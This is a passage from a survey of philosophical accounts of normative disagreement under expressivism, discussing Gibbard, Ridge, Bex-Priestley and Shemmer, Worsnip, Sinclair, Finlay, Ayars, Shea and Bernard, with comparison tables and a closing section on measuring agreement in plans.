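2. They share a project that has standards for forming and keeping attitudes.
3. Given those standards, the difference between their attitudes implies that at least one of them has reason to change.

Alice and Bob are about to paint a fence together. Alice plans to paint it green all over, and Bob plans to paint it blue. They disagree even if neither colour is better, because at least one of them has reason to change plans so that the fence gets painted. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley (2021), in *Disagreement without belief*, describe a variant in which two painters compete to cover more of the fence in their own colour. Their plans still can't both succeed, but the competition gives neither of them a reason to give up, so they don't disagree. For the same reason, the badminton players don't disagree.

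With beliefs, the shared project is finding the truth. Two people disagree only if the difference between their beliefs implies that at least one of them has reason to change their mind. If I believe that London is the capital of Kenya and you believe that Paris is the capital of Spain, we both have reason to change our minds, but not because our beliefs differ. We would disagree if, say, you also believed that London is *not* the capital of Kenya, because then at least one of us must be wrong, however good our evidence was.

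Shemmer and Bex-Priestley also ran a survey to find out whether people apply the word "disagree" to intentions as well as beliefs. In their story, Buba and Kiki live in a community that despises indecision, so when two options seem equally good, they pick one arbitrarily and commit to it. They have decided to spend an evening together, and both think a film and a restaurant would be equally good. Buba picks the film, Kiki picks the restaurant, and each refuses to do anything else. The survey had two hundred participants, and 80 per cent of those who understood the story said that Buba and Kiki disagree.

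If Gibbard's account covers only what people permit and forbid, it doesn't explain this disagreement, because neither Buba nor Kiki thinks the other's choice is wrong. Gibbard could fairly reply that his subject is normative disagreement and that the word "disagreement" has wider uses. But he would then need a separate explanation of those uses, which the theory of shared projects already covers.

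The third condition is about what people have reason to do, so on this theory "they disagree" is itself partly a normative claim. For an expressivist, it partly expresses the speaker's attitude. Two observers who know everything about Linda and Isha could therefore differ over whether the women disagree. One might think a single moral standard applies to both women and requires them to agree, while the other thinks each may settle the question for herself. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer count this as an advantage, because it explains why philosophers have been unable to agree about impasses.

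The theory's implications are less clear for people who share no project. Suppose Amy plans to walk past an injured stranger, while I plan to stop and help even if I am Amy. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer say that people can share a project without acting together, as long as the same standards apply to them. They don't say whether anyone can opt out of the project of living together ethically. If Amy can, she has presumably done so, and the theory implies, as Gibbard conceded, that she and I don't disagree. If she can't, we do.

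An expressivist can say that Amy can't opt out, but this is a normative judgment and Amy will reject it. I will say that we disagree because she has reason to change her mind, and she will reply that she has no such reason and that we merely differ. This is better than Gibbard's concession, since I can say that we disagree without expecting to learn anything from her. But we now also differ over whether she has a reason, and the theory has to settle whether that difference is a disagreement. Applying the three conditions again leads to another judgment about reasons, which Amy can also reject. The regress may be harmless, but the theory then explains my disagreement with Amy only to someone who already agrees with me that morality applies to her.

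Bex-Priestley and Shemmer accept that two people would not disagree if no standards of any kind applied to them. They would be like people who prefer different flavours of ice cream and insist on calling that a disagreement. This seems right, but it doesn't settle the case of Linda and Isha, who each think some standards do apply.

People may share a project just because of what they take for granted when they talk. Pérez Carballo and Santorio argue in *Communication for Expressivists* that people who discuss normative matters must presuppose a single standard on which their attitudes ought to converge. If they are right, I commit myself to something like a shared project as soon as I start arguing with Amy. But this doesn't give the Greeks and the Indians a shared project, because they never talked. Bernard objects more generally that the theory doesn't say which project people share just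 by making normative judgments, so an expressivist who adopts it still has to explain that.

### Two attitudes in one head

In *Disagreement as Interpersonal Incoherence*, Worsnip (2019) holds that, roughly, two people disagree, in a wide sense of the word, if and only if it would be incoherent for a single person to hold both their attitudes. This view resembles Dreier's suggestion about preferences, but it applies to attitudes of all kinds, and it doesn't require the two people to share a project. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley give the example of Becky, who intends to make a time machine, and Kristov, who believes that time travel is impossible. On Worsnip's view they disagree, although one has an intention and the other a belief. Amy and I also disagree on this view, whether or not either of us cares what the other thinks.

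Worsnip denies that plans have centred content, so that his view doesn't imply that two people disagree whenever they intend to do different things. He thinks that when Jenny plans to leave a party, she plans *that Jenny leave*. Serena can plan *that Serena stay*, and one person could coherently have both plans. Many philosophers would reject this view, since if Serena also planned to leave, it would be natural to say that she and Jenny had the same plan. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley also ask what it would be for someone other than Serena to plan that Serena stay. They suggest that it means planning to stay if one is in exactly Serena's situation, which is one of Gibbard's contingency plans. It can't mean planning to make her stay or to persuade her.

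Two people can have plans that would be incoherent in one person without disagreeing with each other. In Bernard's example, you and I are meeting for ice cream and have agreed that whoever arrives first will order the same flavour for both of us. Neither of us minds which flavour it is. I settle arbitrarily on vanilla and you settle on chocolate. My plan also covers the case of being you and arriving first, so I plan to order vanilla in that case, while you plan to order chocolate. No one person could coherently have both plans for that case, so Worsnip's account implies that we disagree, even though we have nothing to disagree about.

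Gibbard can avoid this result because neither of us forbids the other's flavour, just as people who step off with different feet don't forbid each other's choice. Worsnip could likewise apply his test only to judgments about what is permissible and ignore choices between equally good options. But then he would have to say that Buba and Kiki don't disagree either, since their choices were just as arbitrary.

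The two cases differ because you and I have a rule that decides whose flavour we get, so the difference between our plans gives neither of us a reason to change. Buba and Kiki have no such rule, and they won't spend the evening together unless one of them gives way. The theory of shared projects classifies both cases correctly. Worsnip's test can't, because in both cases it would be incoherent for one person to hold both plans.

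Shemmer and Bex-Priestley also doubt that coherence is the right way to explain disagreement. Even if it is valuable for each person to be coherent, it doesn't follow that you and I have any reason to have minds that *would* be coherent if they merged, because minds don't merge. Worsnip accepts that whether attitudes are incoherent is a normative question, but thinks his theory can rely on coherence even if nobody has any reason to be coherent. This makes it harder to see why incoherence between your mind and mine should count as a disagreement.

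A contributor to the symposium on Ridge proposed a variant that avoids the trouble with centred content. Two people disagree if nobody could coherently think that both are thinking truly. If I think "I'm sad" and you think "I'm not", a third person can coherently say that we are both right. Nobody can coherently say this if I judge that Mary should leave and you judge that it is not the case that she should. In the thin sense of "true" that expressivists use, calling a judgment about Mary true means sharing it, and nobody can coherently hold both judgments.

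The variant sorts these cases well, but it relies on the fact that anyone who calls my judgment about Mary true must share it, while someone can call my thought "I'm sad" true without being sad. Ayars and Núñez would say that if the judgment is a plan for my own conduct, it should work like the thought about sadness. An expressivist still has to explain why the judgment works differently.

### Attitudes that cannot all do their work

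Neil Sinclair's *Practical Expressivism* (2021) explains disagreement by what mental states are for. On his definition, which Bernard quotes, two people disagree if they have mental states that "cannot collectively fulfil their constitutive functions". A belief's function is to represent the world accurately, while the function of an attitude such as requiring or forbidding something is to make the world match the attitude. If I require something and you forbid it, we disagree because the world can't match both our attitudes.

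This account treats beliefs and normative attitudes alike and doesn't require anyone to want to consult anyone else. For example, Amy and I disagree because my attitude functions to get her to help the stranger and hers functions to get her home. The account also allows for disagreement between different kinds of state, such as belief and suspended judgment.

Bernard reports an objection by Köhler that this account counts too many pairs of beliefs and desires as disagreements. Suppose you believe that it will rain tomorrow and I want it to stay dry. Your belief fulfils its function only if it rains, and my desire fulfils its function only if it doesn't, so the account implies that we disagree. But I may believe the forecast as firmly as you do, in which case we don't disagree about whether it will rain.

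Another of Sinclair's critics, Toppinen, objects that the account can't handle agent-relative judgments, which were also a problem for Stevenson's. On Sinclair's account, if I think my poker opponent ought to fold but hope that he raises, I seem to disagree with myself. Bernard replies on Sinclair's behalf that the book is about morality and the rules by which people coordinate their lives, not about poker. This is a fair defense, but it means Sinclair's account doesn't cover normative disagreement in general. Bernard thinks the definition of disagreement can be kept if normative judgments have a different function, and he builds his own theory on this idea.

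### Conflicting attitudes without expressivism

These accounts all try to help expressivists explain disagreement, but a philosopher who thinks that "ought" describes facts can also appeal to conflicting attitudes. Finlay (2014) does this in *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*. On his view, to say that someone ought to do something is roughly to say that some end is more likely to come about if she does it than if she does anything else. The speaker usually leaves the end unstated, and different speakers can have different ends in mind.

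This theory also seems unable to explain disagreement through the meaning of "ought", so Finlay explains it through the speakers' preferences, as Stevenson would. In one of Finlay's examples, somebody has poisoned Frank's dog, and Frank is taking revenge by cutting down a tree so that it falls towards his neighbour's house. Dora tells him that he ought to stop, and he answers that he ought to carry on. Dora means that stopping would best protect the neighbour's property, and Frank means that continuing would best serve his revenge. Both claims can be true, but Dora also conveys that she wants Frank to stop, and he conveys that he wants to go on. These preferences conflict, although neither is part of what "ought" means.

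Finlay also argues that his theory handles some cases better than Gibbard's does. Sadie, a kidnapper, forces Angie to play Russian roulette with one of two six-chambered revolvers, and will release her if she survives. Angie knows that Sadie loaded one bullet into the left revolver and three into the right, so she concludes that she ought to use the left. Bertie, another captive, knows that five people have already used the left revolver and survived, and that nobody has spun the cylinder since it was loaded, so the next shot from it will be fatal. He has time only to whisper, "You ought to use the right one."

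Angie's plan is for her situation with what she knows, and Bertie's is for her situation with what he knows. A sensible person could have both plans, even though Bertie seems to disagree with Angie. Finlay reports that Gibbard accepted this in conversation and denied that the two genuinely disagree. Finlay can say that they do, because Angie prefers to use the left revolver and Bertie prefers that she use the right. He adds that Bertie seems to disagree with Angie without her disagreeing with him, because her preference was provisional and she would give it up for one based on better information. An account that relies only on inconsistent beliefs or plans would make the disagreement mutual.

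Sadie could also say afterwards, to gloat, "You ought to have used the right one." She never wanted Angie to survive, so she isn't expressing a preference for the safer choice. Finlay thinks she indicates a hypothetical preference: if she had wanted Angie to survive, she would have preferred that Angie use the right revolver. My judgment that my poker opponent ought to fold can work the same way, since I would prefer him to fold if I wanted him to win. The theory also doesn't require anyone to plan to be a country, or to plan to be a tree to judge that trees ought to have deep roots.

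In *Disagreement Lost and Found*, Finlay considers an objection about how people express disagreement. If one person says that Elmer ought to receive an inheritance, another can reply, "That's false." But if two people are choosing a restaurant and one says "I like Mexican", it would be odd for the other to reply, "That's false, I like Thai." If both exchanges are conflicts of preference, they should allow the same replies. Finlay answers that most speakers don't realise that "ought" claims are relative to ends, and often can't tell whether a dispute is about ends or facts. He also cites surveys in which people were reluctant to call either side of a moral dispute wrong when the two sides clearly started from different standards.

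Finlay's account handles Núñez's chess case less well. Jack thinks that Sally ought to castle, and Judy thinks that she ought not to. They have different ends in mind, so both claims can be true on his theory, and neither Jack nor Judy wants Sally to castle. Their hypothetical preferences differ, but only because each depends on a different end. Finlay therefore has to say that Jack and Judy don't disagree. On Gibbard's account, they at least think differently about what to do in Sally's position.

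Even so, Finlay's challenge weakens the case for expressivism. If conflicting attitudes are enough for disagreement, a descriptive theory can appeal to them too, so expressivists can't claim persistent disagreement as evidence for their view. Otherwise, expressivists must explain what else disagreement requires, just as everyone else must.

The table below applies the accounts to five cases. The answer in brackets is what most people would probably say if asked whether the two people disagree. Finlay's account covers only claims about what someone ought to do, and three of the cases include no such claim.

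| Account | Badminton players (no) | Amy and me at an impasse (yes) | Jack and Judy on Sally's move (yes) | Ice-cream plans (no) | Buba and Kiki's evening (yes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gibbard in 2003: thinking together helps | No | No | Yes, if they could learn from each other | No | No |
| Ridge: conflicting advice | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear, since both think either option is fine |
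| Bex-Priestley and Shemmer: reason to change, given a shared project | No | Only if Amy can't opt out of morality | Only if they share a standard for how to play | No | Yes |
| Worsnip: incoherent in one head | No, if each plans for both sides of the net | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sinclair: functions that can't all be fulfilled | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Jack also disagrees with himself | No | Yes |
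| Finlay: conflicting preferences | Not covered | Yes | No | Not covered | Not covered |

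## 2021 to 2025: deciding for others, and its critics

Ayars replaces Gibbard's plans for one's own conduct with decisions made for the person being judged, rather than trying to explain how Gibbard's plans could conflict. On her view, to judge that Mary should leave her marriage is to decide, for Mary, that she leave. If I judge that she should leave and you judge that it is not the case that she should, our decisions conflict because both concern Mary's conduct, and I forbid her to stay while you permit it.

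The egomaniac is no longer a problem either. He can decide to serve Mary's interests if he turns out to be Mary, and also decide that Mary, who is in fact someone else, is to serve his.

Gibbard denied that Holmes can decide for Mrs Hudson, so Ayars has to show that deciding for others is possible. She also has to explain how I can decide that Mary leave without being at all inclined to help her go.

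### Choosing someone else's dinner

Ayars uses "decision" to mean what concludes deliberation. A decision settles which options are acceptable, and if all goes well the person then forms an intention to take one of them. She distinguishes decisions from intentions because people also form intentions when they pick between equally good options or act against their own judgment. She compares a decision to a passenger who settles the route by reading the map and calling out the turns while someone else drives.

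One person can decide what another should do. Suppose we are in a restaurant, and I ask you to tell me what to get because you know the menu better than I do. You think about my tastes and my budget and say "Get the burrito" or "You should get the burrito". If I then order it, your conclusion has settled what I do, as my own conclusions normally would. If you had only mentioned that the burritos are good here, you would have left the decision to me.

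People seldom hand over decisions so completely. Ayars thinks it is more typical to reason with someone about what to do until she reaches the same decision herself. But people also judge what strangers and enemies should do, often without telling anyone. Ayars argues that "should" means the same in all these cases, so it expresses a decision even when nobody has asked for one. She adds that Gibbard already allows decisions that can have no effect, such as the alcoholic's plan to stay sober on Saturday. She says a well-founded decision is not defective just because nobody carries it out, any more than a true belief is defective because it never guides anyone's action.

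To explain why I needn't help Mary leave, Ayars borrows A. S. Roth's distinction between the person who makes a decision and the person who is supposed to carry it out. When I decide for myself, I am both. When you decide that I get the burrito, the intention is supposed to arise in me, and you needn't care whether I order it. Desires and preferences, by contrast, move the person who has them, so Ayars does not identify my judgment with a preference that Mary leave. I can also decide that my poker opponent is to fold while hoping that he raises. Ayars therefore seems able to combine a common subject for disagreement with the freedom to judge what one's enemies ought to do, which Núñez thought an expressivist could not do.

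But the restaurant example doesn't show that Gibbard is wrong. He could say that "You should get the burrito" expresses your plan for being me, which you tell me because I asked. On either account, your thinking settles what I do. Ayars finds better evidence in a case where the restaurant is running out of burritos.

### The last burrito

Suppose you know that only one burrito is left. You tell me that I should get it, and then you order it yourself. I could fairly complain that you had just said it should be mine. Ayars explains this by saying that decisions must be corealizable, which means that it must be possible to carry them all out together, even when they are about different people. Just as I can't coherently decide to spend the same afternoon at the beach and at the cinema, you can't coherently decide that I get the last burrito and that you get it.

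Gibbard's account puts no such limit on judgments about different people. You can plan to order the burrito in your own position and also to order it if you are me, since you will never be in both positions.

Ayars (2024), in *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*, argues that the requirement applies even to judgments that nobody voices. On her view, if I privately conclude that Aisha should climb Kilimanjaro, it would be incoherent for me also to conclude that I should stop her.

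The requirement leads to an argument against rational egoism, the view that each person should do whatever is best for himself. Suppose you and I both want something that only one of us can have. An egoist has to judge that I should take it and that you should take it. On Ayars's view, he has then decided that I take it and that you take it, and nobody could carry out both decisions. She concludes that nobody can coherently accept egoism, not that it is false.

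Ayars and Rosen discuss the argument's history in *Noncognitivism and agent-centered norms* (2022). In 1957 Brian Medlin used a version of noncognitivism, the family of theories that includes expressivism, to argue that egoism is incoherent. Dreier replied in 1996 that this was a problem for noncognitivism, not egoism, because a theory of what normative judgments are should be more or less neutral about which of them to accept. Ayars and Rosen suggest that egoism, as philosophers usually state it, may really be odd, in which case noncognitivism helps explain why.

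Ayars supports this with a case about advice. Alice and Bob both want the same object and ask you what to do. It would be strange to tell Alice that she should take it and Bob that he should take it. But this may be strange only because you are advising them both at once. Ayars herself gives an example that points the other way, in which a burglar judges, seemingly without confusion, that the homeowner should call the police and that he should cut the phone lines so that she can't.

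Ayars answers that the burglar means, or ought to mean, that the homeowner should *try* to call and that he should *try* to stop her. Both of them can try. The same answer applies to the badminton players. If each judged that she herself should win, their decisions would not be corealizable, but they can agree that both should try to win. Ayars accepts that an egoist can likewise say that everyone should try to do what is best for himself. Her argument therefore gives the egoist no reason to care about anyone else.

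It is also unclear whether the appeal to trying removes the incoherence. I can't sensibly decide to try to catch the nine o'clock train and also decide to try to miss it, even if I could make both attempts. So coherence in one person's decisions requires more than corealizability. If my decisions for other people must fit together as my decisions for myself do, the burglar's two judgments about trying should be incoherent too. Ayars could reply that this extra requirement applies only to intentions, which each person forms for herself. But then corealizability might also apply only to intentions, and the burglar would not have needed the appeal to trying.

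In the 2024 chapter, Ayars extends the requirement from decisions to reasons. If I count the happiness Aisha would get from climbing as a reason for her to climb, I must also count it as a reason not to slash her tyres to stop her. According to Ayars, any reason for one person to act is therefore an equally strong reason for everyone else not to interfere. This is plausible when someone interferes on a whim, but much less so when two parents are fighting over a bottle of medicine that each needs to save their own child. Ayars has to say that each parent's reasons for taking the medicine are balanced by the other's. She suggests that each still has an extra reason to try, because a parent who simply gave way would be treating her child as no more important to her than anyone else's. That explains why a parent shouldn't hand over the bottle without a struggle, but not why she has more reason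 to succeed than to make a sincere attempt and fail.

### One visitor a weekend

Shea argues in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can’t Pick up the Moral Slack*, published in the same volume of *Oxford Studies in Metaethics*, that people often make coherent judgments that violate Ayars's requirement. In one example, Bob has promised to visit his lonely great-aunt in her nursing home this weekend, but his sister Ann knows that he has booked a luxury getaway instead. Covid restrictions allow the aunt only one visitor per weekend. Bob should visit, but since he won't, Ann should.

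Bob and Ann can't both visit, so on Ayars's view these judgments are incoherent. But when Ann decides to go, she has no reason to stop thinking that Bob ought to be going. She is doing his job for him, and she could hardly see it that way if she no longer thought the visit was his responsibility.

Shea points out that the obvious reply, that Ann should visit only *if Bob doesn't*, just delays the problem. The decision that Bob visit and the decision that Ann visit if he doesn't are corealizable. But once Ann learns that Bob isn't going, she can conclude unconditionally that she should visit. Bob still should too, because he made a promise and being predictably selfish doesn't release him from it.

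On Gibbard's account, Ann's plans are consistent. She plans to visit in her own position, and she also plans to visit if she is Bob. She can't be in both positions at once, and a conditional plan counts as carried out if its condition is never met. The plans don't conflict because each is for her own conduct in one position at a time. That same feature made it hard for Gibbard to explain why you and I disagree about Mary. Ayars's account gives that disagreement a common subject, but it makes Ann's ordinary reasoning incoherent.

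Ayars replies in a footnote, which she calls only a gesture at a response. When we ask what Ann should do, we take as given that Bob won't visit, so the options are that Ann visits or that she doesn't. When we ask what Bob should do, we no longer take that as given, and the options are that only he visits or that only Ann does. The two judgments seem coherent together because they are answers to different questions.

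Shea considers a similar proposal, on which the meaning of "ought" depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. She objects that Ayars would need to explain this variation in terms of decisions, and would need a subtler requirement than corealizability. Ayars's reply also weakens her own argument that egoism is incoherent, because if a change of question can make Ann coherent, it can do the same for some egoists. An egoist who sees that her rival is about to give up can reason exactly as Ann does: "He should take it, but he won't, so I should."

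### Claire and the spa

Shea's other case involves only one person's choices, and it bears on Gibbard's view as well as Ayars's. Claire's uncle is in hospital and needs company. She can drive there and visit him, which would be best, or stay at home and call him. She can't do both, because there is no phone signal near the hospital. But Claire hates hospitals, and whenever she sets out to visit, she goes for a massage at the spa next door instead. Nothing compels her to do this, so she could visit her uncle, but she won't. It is natural to say that Claire should visit, but that since she won't, she should stay at home and call.

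Whether both judgments are correct depends on a dispute in ethics. According to possibilism, a person should do something if and only if it is, or is part of, the best course of action available to her. According to actualism, she should do something if and only if what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she didn't.

| What Claire could do | How good it would be | Possibilism | Actualism |
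| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive to the hospital and visit | Best | She should | She should |
| Stay at home and call | Second best | Not the case that she should | She should |
| Drive off and end up at the spa | Worst | Not the case that she should | Not the case that she should |

The possibilist says that Claire shouldn't call, because she could do something better. The actualist compares calling with what she would do if she didn't call, which is to go to the spa and leave her uncle alone. Calling and visiting are each better than that, so the actualist says she should do each of them.

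Gibbard's model can't represent the actualist as coherent. The judgment that Claire should visit rules out every hyperplan that permits anything but visiting in her circumstances. The judgment that she should call rules out every hyperplan that permits anything but calling, so no hyperplan is compatible with both. Gibbard can't say that the plans are for different positions, because both are for being Claire. As it stands, his theory is therefore not neutral between possibilism and actualism, and neither is Ayars's. This is awkward because many philosophers find possibilism implausible. For example, it implies that a man who always loses his temper at faculty meetings should go to the next one and behave himself, even if it is certain that he won't.

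Expressivists could say that only one of the actualist's judgments is meant to guide Claire's actions. Shea answers that actualists intend both to guide action. She also thinks that someone as irrational as Claire might really be committed to intentions she can't combine. Expressivists could instead treat plans as relative to a set of options. Claire would then plan to visit when choosing among all her options, and plan to call when choosing among all her options except visiting. Shea allows that this would make the actualist coherent, but points out that expressivists would still build a position on a disputed ethical question into their account of planning.

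This case seems less damaging than the one about the aunt. Ann can treat Bob's absence as a fact about the world, like the visiting rules, and work out what to do given that fact. Claire can't treat her own failure in quite that way while she is still deciding whether to visit. Most of what we want to tell her is captured by an ordinary contingency plan, "If you aren't going to visit, call." An actualist will want to say more, but many people would not.

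Shea raises another problem that affects Gibbard more than Ayars. Suppose the nursing home allows any number of visitors, but the aunt finds more than one relative at a time overwhelming. Bob should visit, and Ann should visit because he won't, but it is false that they should both be there. Judging what two people should jointly do therefore differs from judging what each should do. Gibbard would have to treat the joint judgment as a plan for being Ann and Bob at once, which is no easier than planning to be a country. Ayars can perhaps say that we decide for the pair.

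### Intentions in Mary, intentions in Ann

Bernard keeps Ayars's view that normative judgments are decisions, but he rejects the requirement that decisions be corealizable. He combines her view with Sinclair's idea that two states of mind disagree when they can't both fulfil their functions. But he thinks the function of a decision is to bring about an intention in the person it is for, not to make the world match the decision. Two judgments therefore disagree when they can't together bring about consistent intentions in a particular person. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, he counts intentions as consistent, roughly, if the person could carry them all out.

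If I judge that Mary should leave and you judge that she should stay, we have each made a decision for Mary, and she couldn't consistently intend to follow both. We therefore disagree, even if Mary never hears of our conversation and neither of us respects the other's opinion. The ancient Greeks and Indians disagree in the same way if each people has decided for everyone how to treat the dead.

Ayars's original example is harder for Bernard. I judge that Mary should leave, while you judge only that it is not the case that she should, so your decision leaves her free to go or stay. If she forms the intention to leave, she does what mine requires and yours permits, and both decisions seem to have worked. Bernard's discussion of Aisha avoids this difficulty by treating the opposing judgment as the view that she should *not* climb. He could say that your decision about Mary has the function of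 leaving open the option of staying, which mine has the function of closing. That is probably the right answer, but it locates our disagreement in what we forbid and permit, as Ayars does, and not in a clash between the intentions we would produce.

The theory is more successful with the aunt example. The decision that Bob visit has the function of bringing about an intention in Bob, and the decision that Ann visit has the function of bringing about one in Ann. Neither needs to have inconsistent intentions, so both decisions can fulfil their functions even though only one visit can take place. The burglar and the egoist are coherent for the same reason. A poker player can judge that his opponent ought to raise and that he ought to get the opponent to fold. Bernard can accept all these judgments without rewriting them as judgments about trying. His theory doesn't help with Claire, though,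 because she would have to intend both to visit and to call.

Bernard also has to explain what was wrong with telling me to get the last burrito and then ordering it yourself, since on his theory your two decisions call for intentions in different people. He replaces Ayars's explanation with one based on Bratman's account of shared intentions. When people intend to do something together, their individual intentions depend on one another and have to fit together. If we have agreed to share a taxi, but I will only take an Uber and you will only take a black cab, we disagree. The same intentions would not be a disagreement if we were going in opposite directions. Bernard suggests that people who eat together usually coordinate in this way, so your decision that I get the burrito is partly a decision to leave it for me.

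This is a sensible account of the dinner case, but Bernard still has to say when a decision calls for shared intentions. He suggests that the burrito case and the egoist's probably differ psychologically, but he doesn't say how. He also needs to explain why it sounds incoherent to judge that Aisha should climb and that I should stop her, when she and I are not doing anything together. He answers that such judgments usually come from weighing reasons badly, which seems right. If Aisha and I were competing to set the same record, the two judgments together would sound ruthless but not incoherent.

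Another objection is that people can disagree about a value while agreeing about what to do. You and I may both think that I shouldn't trip up a friend, but disagree about whether it would be entertaining. Bernard replies that people also disagree when they give incompatible weights to the same consideration. If I count the entertainment as a point in favour of tripping him and you give it no weight, our judgments can't both help settle what I should do. This extends the theory naturally, because weighing a consideration has a function in deliberation, just as a decision has one in producing intentions.

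Bernard's treatment of different kinds of "ought" is less convincing. I may think I ought to buy a jacket on aesthetic grounds but ought not to on financial grounds, without disagreeing with myself. Bernard says I have made one decision for a version of myself who cares only about looks and another for a version who cares only about money. On this view, two people who disagree about whether the jacket is worth buying for its looks are deciding for someone who doesn't exist. This brings back the remote hypothetical cases that made Gibbard's contingency plans seem strange. It is also hard to see how a decision could have the function of producing an intention in an imaginary person.

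A similar doubt about the theory as a whole arises when I judge what a poker opponent should do but keep the judgment to myself so that it won't influence him. Bernard can say, with Ayars, that normative judgments in general exist to guide people's intentions, even if this one never will. But Gibbard thinks we judge other people's situations to rehearse for our own lives. If he is right, my judgment has no function in my opponent's mind, and Bernard can't use such a function to explain why I disagree with someone who thinks my opponent should raise.

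## What it takes to agree in plans

The accounts so far are attempts to explain when two people disagree. But people who don't disagree may not agree either, because one or both of them may have no view. Gibbard's hyperplans, which settle what one may do in every possible circumstance, help distinguish three relations that are all called agreement. Two people have identical plans if they leave open exactly the same hyperplans. They share a verdict on a question if every hyperplan that either of them leaves open settles it the same way. They are compatible if they leave open at least one hyperplan in common.

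### Compatible without agreeing

If we consider only Caesar's position when there is a plot, three hyperplans matter: G permits only going to the Senate, S permits only staying at home, and B permits both. Portia thinks that Caesar may go and has no view about whether he may also stay, so she leaves open {G, B}. Calpurnia thinks that he may stay and has no view about whether he may also go, so she leaves open {S, B}. Their views are compatible, since both leave B open, but they agree on nothing of substance. A claim that both accept must hold on every hyperplan that either leaves open, and between them they leave open all three. They therefore share only claims that no planner could reject, such as that Caesar may do at least one of the two.

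| Two people | Hyperplans they leave open | Identical? | Same verdict on whether Caesar may go? | Compatible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portia and Calpurnia | {G, B} and {S, B} | No | No | Yes |
| Two people with no view at all | {G, S, B} and {G, S, B} | Yes | No, neither has one | Yes |
| One who thinks he must go and one who thinks he may do either | {G} and {B} | No | Yes | No |

The last two people agree that Caesar may go but disagree about whether he may stay, so it makes little sense to ask whether they agree without specifying the claim.

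Compatibility is also a weak basis for a group decision. Suppose Cicero joins the two women. He is sure that only one of the two acts is right but can't tell which, so he leaves open {G, S}. He is compatible with Portia because they both leave open G, and with Calpurnia because they both leave open S. No two members of the group disagree, but no hyperplan suits all three, so they can't settle on a plan unless somebody changes their mind.

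In conversation, agreement also has to be open. In his 2022 reply to critics, Gibbard describes the common ground of a conversation as the states of mind "on which we have openly come to accord". Two strangers may both think that Caesar must go, but neither can take that verdict for granted in talking to the other until one of them has said so.

### The Christmas shift

Two people can agree about what everyone ought to do and still get in each other's way. They can also disagree about it and get on perfectly well, as the two headache sufferers with one dose of painkiller did. Each combination of agreement and practical clash is possible:

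| | No practical clash | Practical clash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agreement in plan** | Two drivers meet on a narrow mountain road. Both think that whoever is going downhill should reverse. | A prosecutor and a defence lawyer both think that each side's lawyer should do all she legally can to win. |
| **Disagreement in plan** | A ward needs one nurse on Christmas Day. One nurse thinks people ought to be with their families that day, and the other thinks they ought to work it for the extra pay. | Two sisters inherit a house. One thinks heirs ought to keep a family home, and the other thinks they ought to sell it and give the money away. |

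The two lawyers agree in plan, since each would do what the other is doing if they changed places, even though only one can win the case. The nurses disagree in plan, because each thinks the other is making a mistake, yet the choices they disagree about make the rota easy to fill. So whether people's actions fit together or clash is no evidence of whether they agree in plan.

In a 2003 passage that Olin (2022) quotes in *Comic Disagreement*, Gibbard points out that whether two people's reactions conflict can depend on what they are trying to do. You say "Yum!" to asparagus and I say "Yech!" If we are dividing up the food, we don't disagree, and you get the asparagus. If we are trying to work out a common standard of taste, we have something to resolve.

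Because the lawyers share a plan for every role, they agree on how each should behave, and neither can object when the other does what she herself would do in that position. This may matter a good deal to people who must keep dealing with each other after one of them has lost. But the drivers avoid a clash only because their shared plan happens to give the two roles compatible acts.

Even when the acts do fit together, the results can be bad for everyone. In his Tanner Lectures, Gibbard imagines two fathers on opposite banks of some rapids, where two canoes, each carrying two children, have capsized. Each father's own children are in the canoe farther from him. He can save both children in the nearer canoe, or one of his own. Suppose both think a father should put his own children first. They agree about both roles, and neither stops the other from carrying out his plan, but each loses a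 child. If both had planned to save as many children as possible, nobody would have drowned. The fathers might see this if they asked what the two of them ought to do together. But Ridge denies that an individual can plan for being a group. If he is right, the fathers can't answer that question by making a plan for each father's position.

### 990 cases out of 1,000

Most people agree in some of their plans and not in others. How much they agree depends on how important each case is, as well as on the number of cases they agree about. Suppose two doctors compare their plans for 1,000 situations on the ward and agree about 990, but the other ten concern when to withdraw life support. The doctors agree about 99 per cent of the cases. If each of the ten matters 1,000 times as much as a routine case, however, they agree on only 990 units of importance out of 10,990, or about 9 per cent.

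Neither figure is the correct one, because how much a case matters is a normative question, and the doctors may disagree about that too. Weighting cases by how likely they are to come up would help the doctors decide whether they can work together, but it would be a poor measure of agreement in Gibbard's sense, since it would give no weight to disagreement about Caesar.

The count also depends on how finely one describes the cases. Say the doctors agree about nine situations out of ten. If the disputed situation is divided into 91 more specific ones, and the doctors disagree about each, they now agree about nine out of 100, though neither has changed her mind. Finer descriptions can also reveal existing disagreements. Both doctors may plan to tell patients the truth but disagree about a patient who has asked not to know. Gibbard's plans are for being in *precisely* someone's situation, so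 if two people agree about such a situation, no finer description could reveal a disagreement. But there are infinitely many such situations, and nobody can say what share of them two people agree about without first deciding how to weight them.

Counting the claims people accept, rather than the situations they plan for, leads to a different problem. The usual measure of how far apart two people's judgments are is the number of propositions on which they differ. Duddy and Piggins (2012) criticise this measure in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*. Suppose you and I both think that Mary should see a lawyer, but only I think that she should leave her marriage. Then we also disagree about whether she should see a lawyer *and* leave, so the usual measure puts us two propositions apart. Duddy and Piggins think the distance should be one, because our disagreement about the combined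 claim follows from our disagreement about leaving. They propose axioms that determine a different measure.

A hyperplan can combine any choice in one situation with any choice in another, so situations are not logically linked in this way. But people's plans for different situations tend to come from the same few concerns. The doctors' ten disputes about life support may be one dispute, about whether a patient's earlier wishes still bind when she can no longer express any. If they settled that, all ten might disappear. So ten disagreements with one source may be easier to resolve than three unrelated ones.

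### One bridge, two reasons

People can also give the same answer for opposite reasons. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) describes a poor country with old crafts and a peaceful way of life, separated by a river from a rich and fast-growing neighbour. Everyone in the poor country wants a bridge. One group wants it because they expect the arrival of many goods and people to end a way of life they consider backward. The other group treasures that way of life and wants the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little extra convenience. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree. Mongin calls their unanimity "spurious" and argues that it gives the organisation no reason to build.

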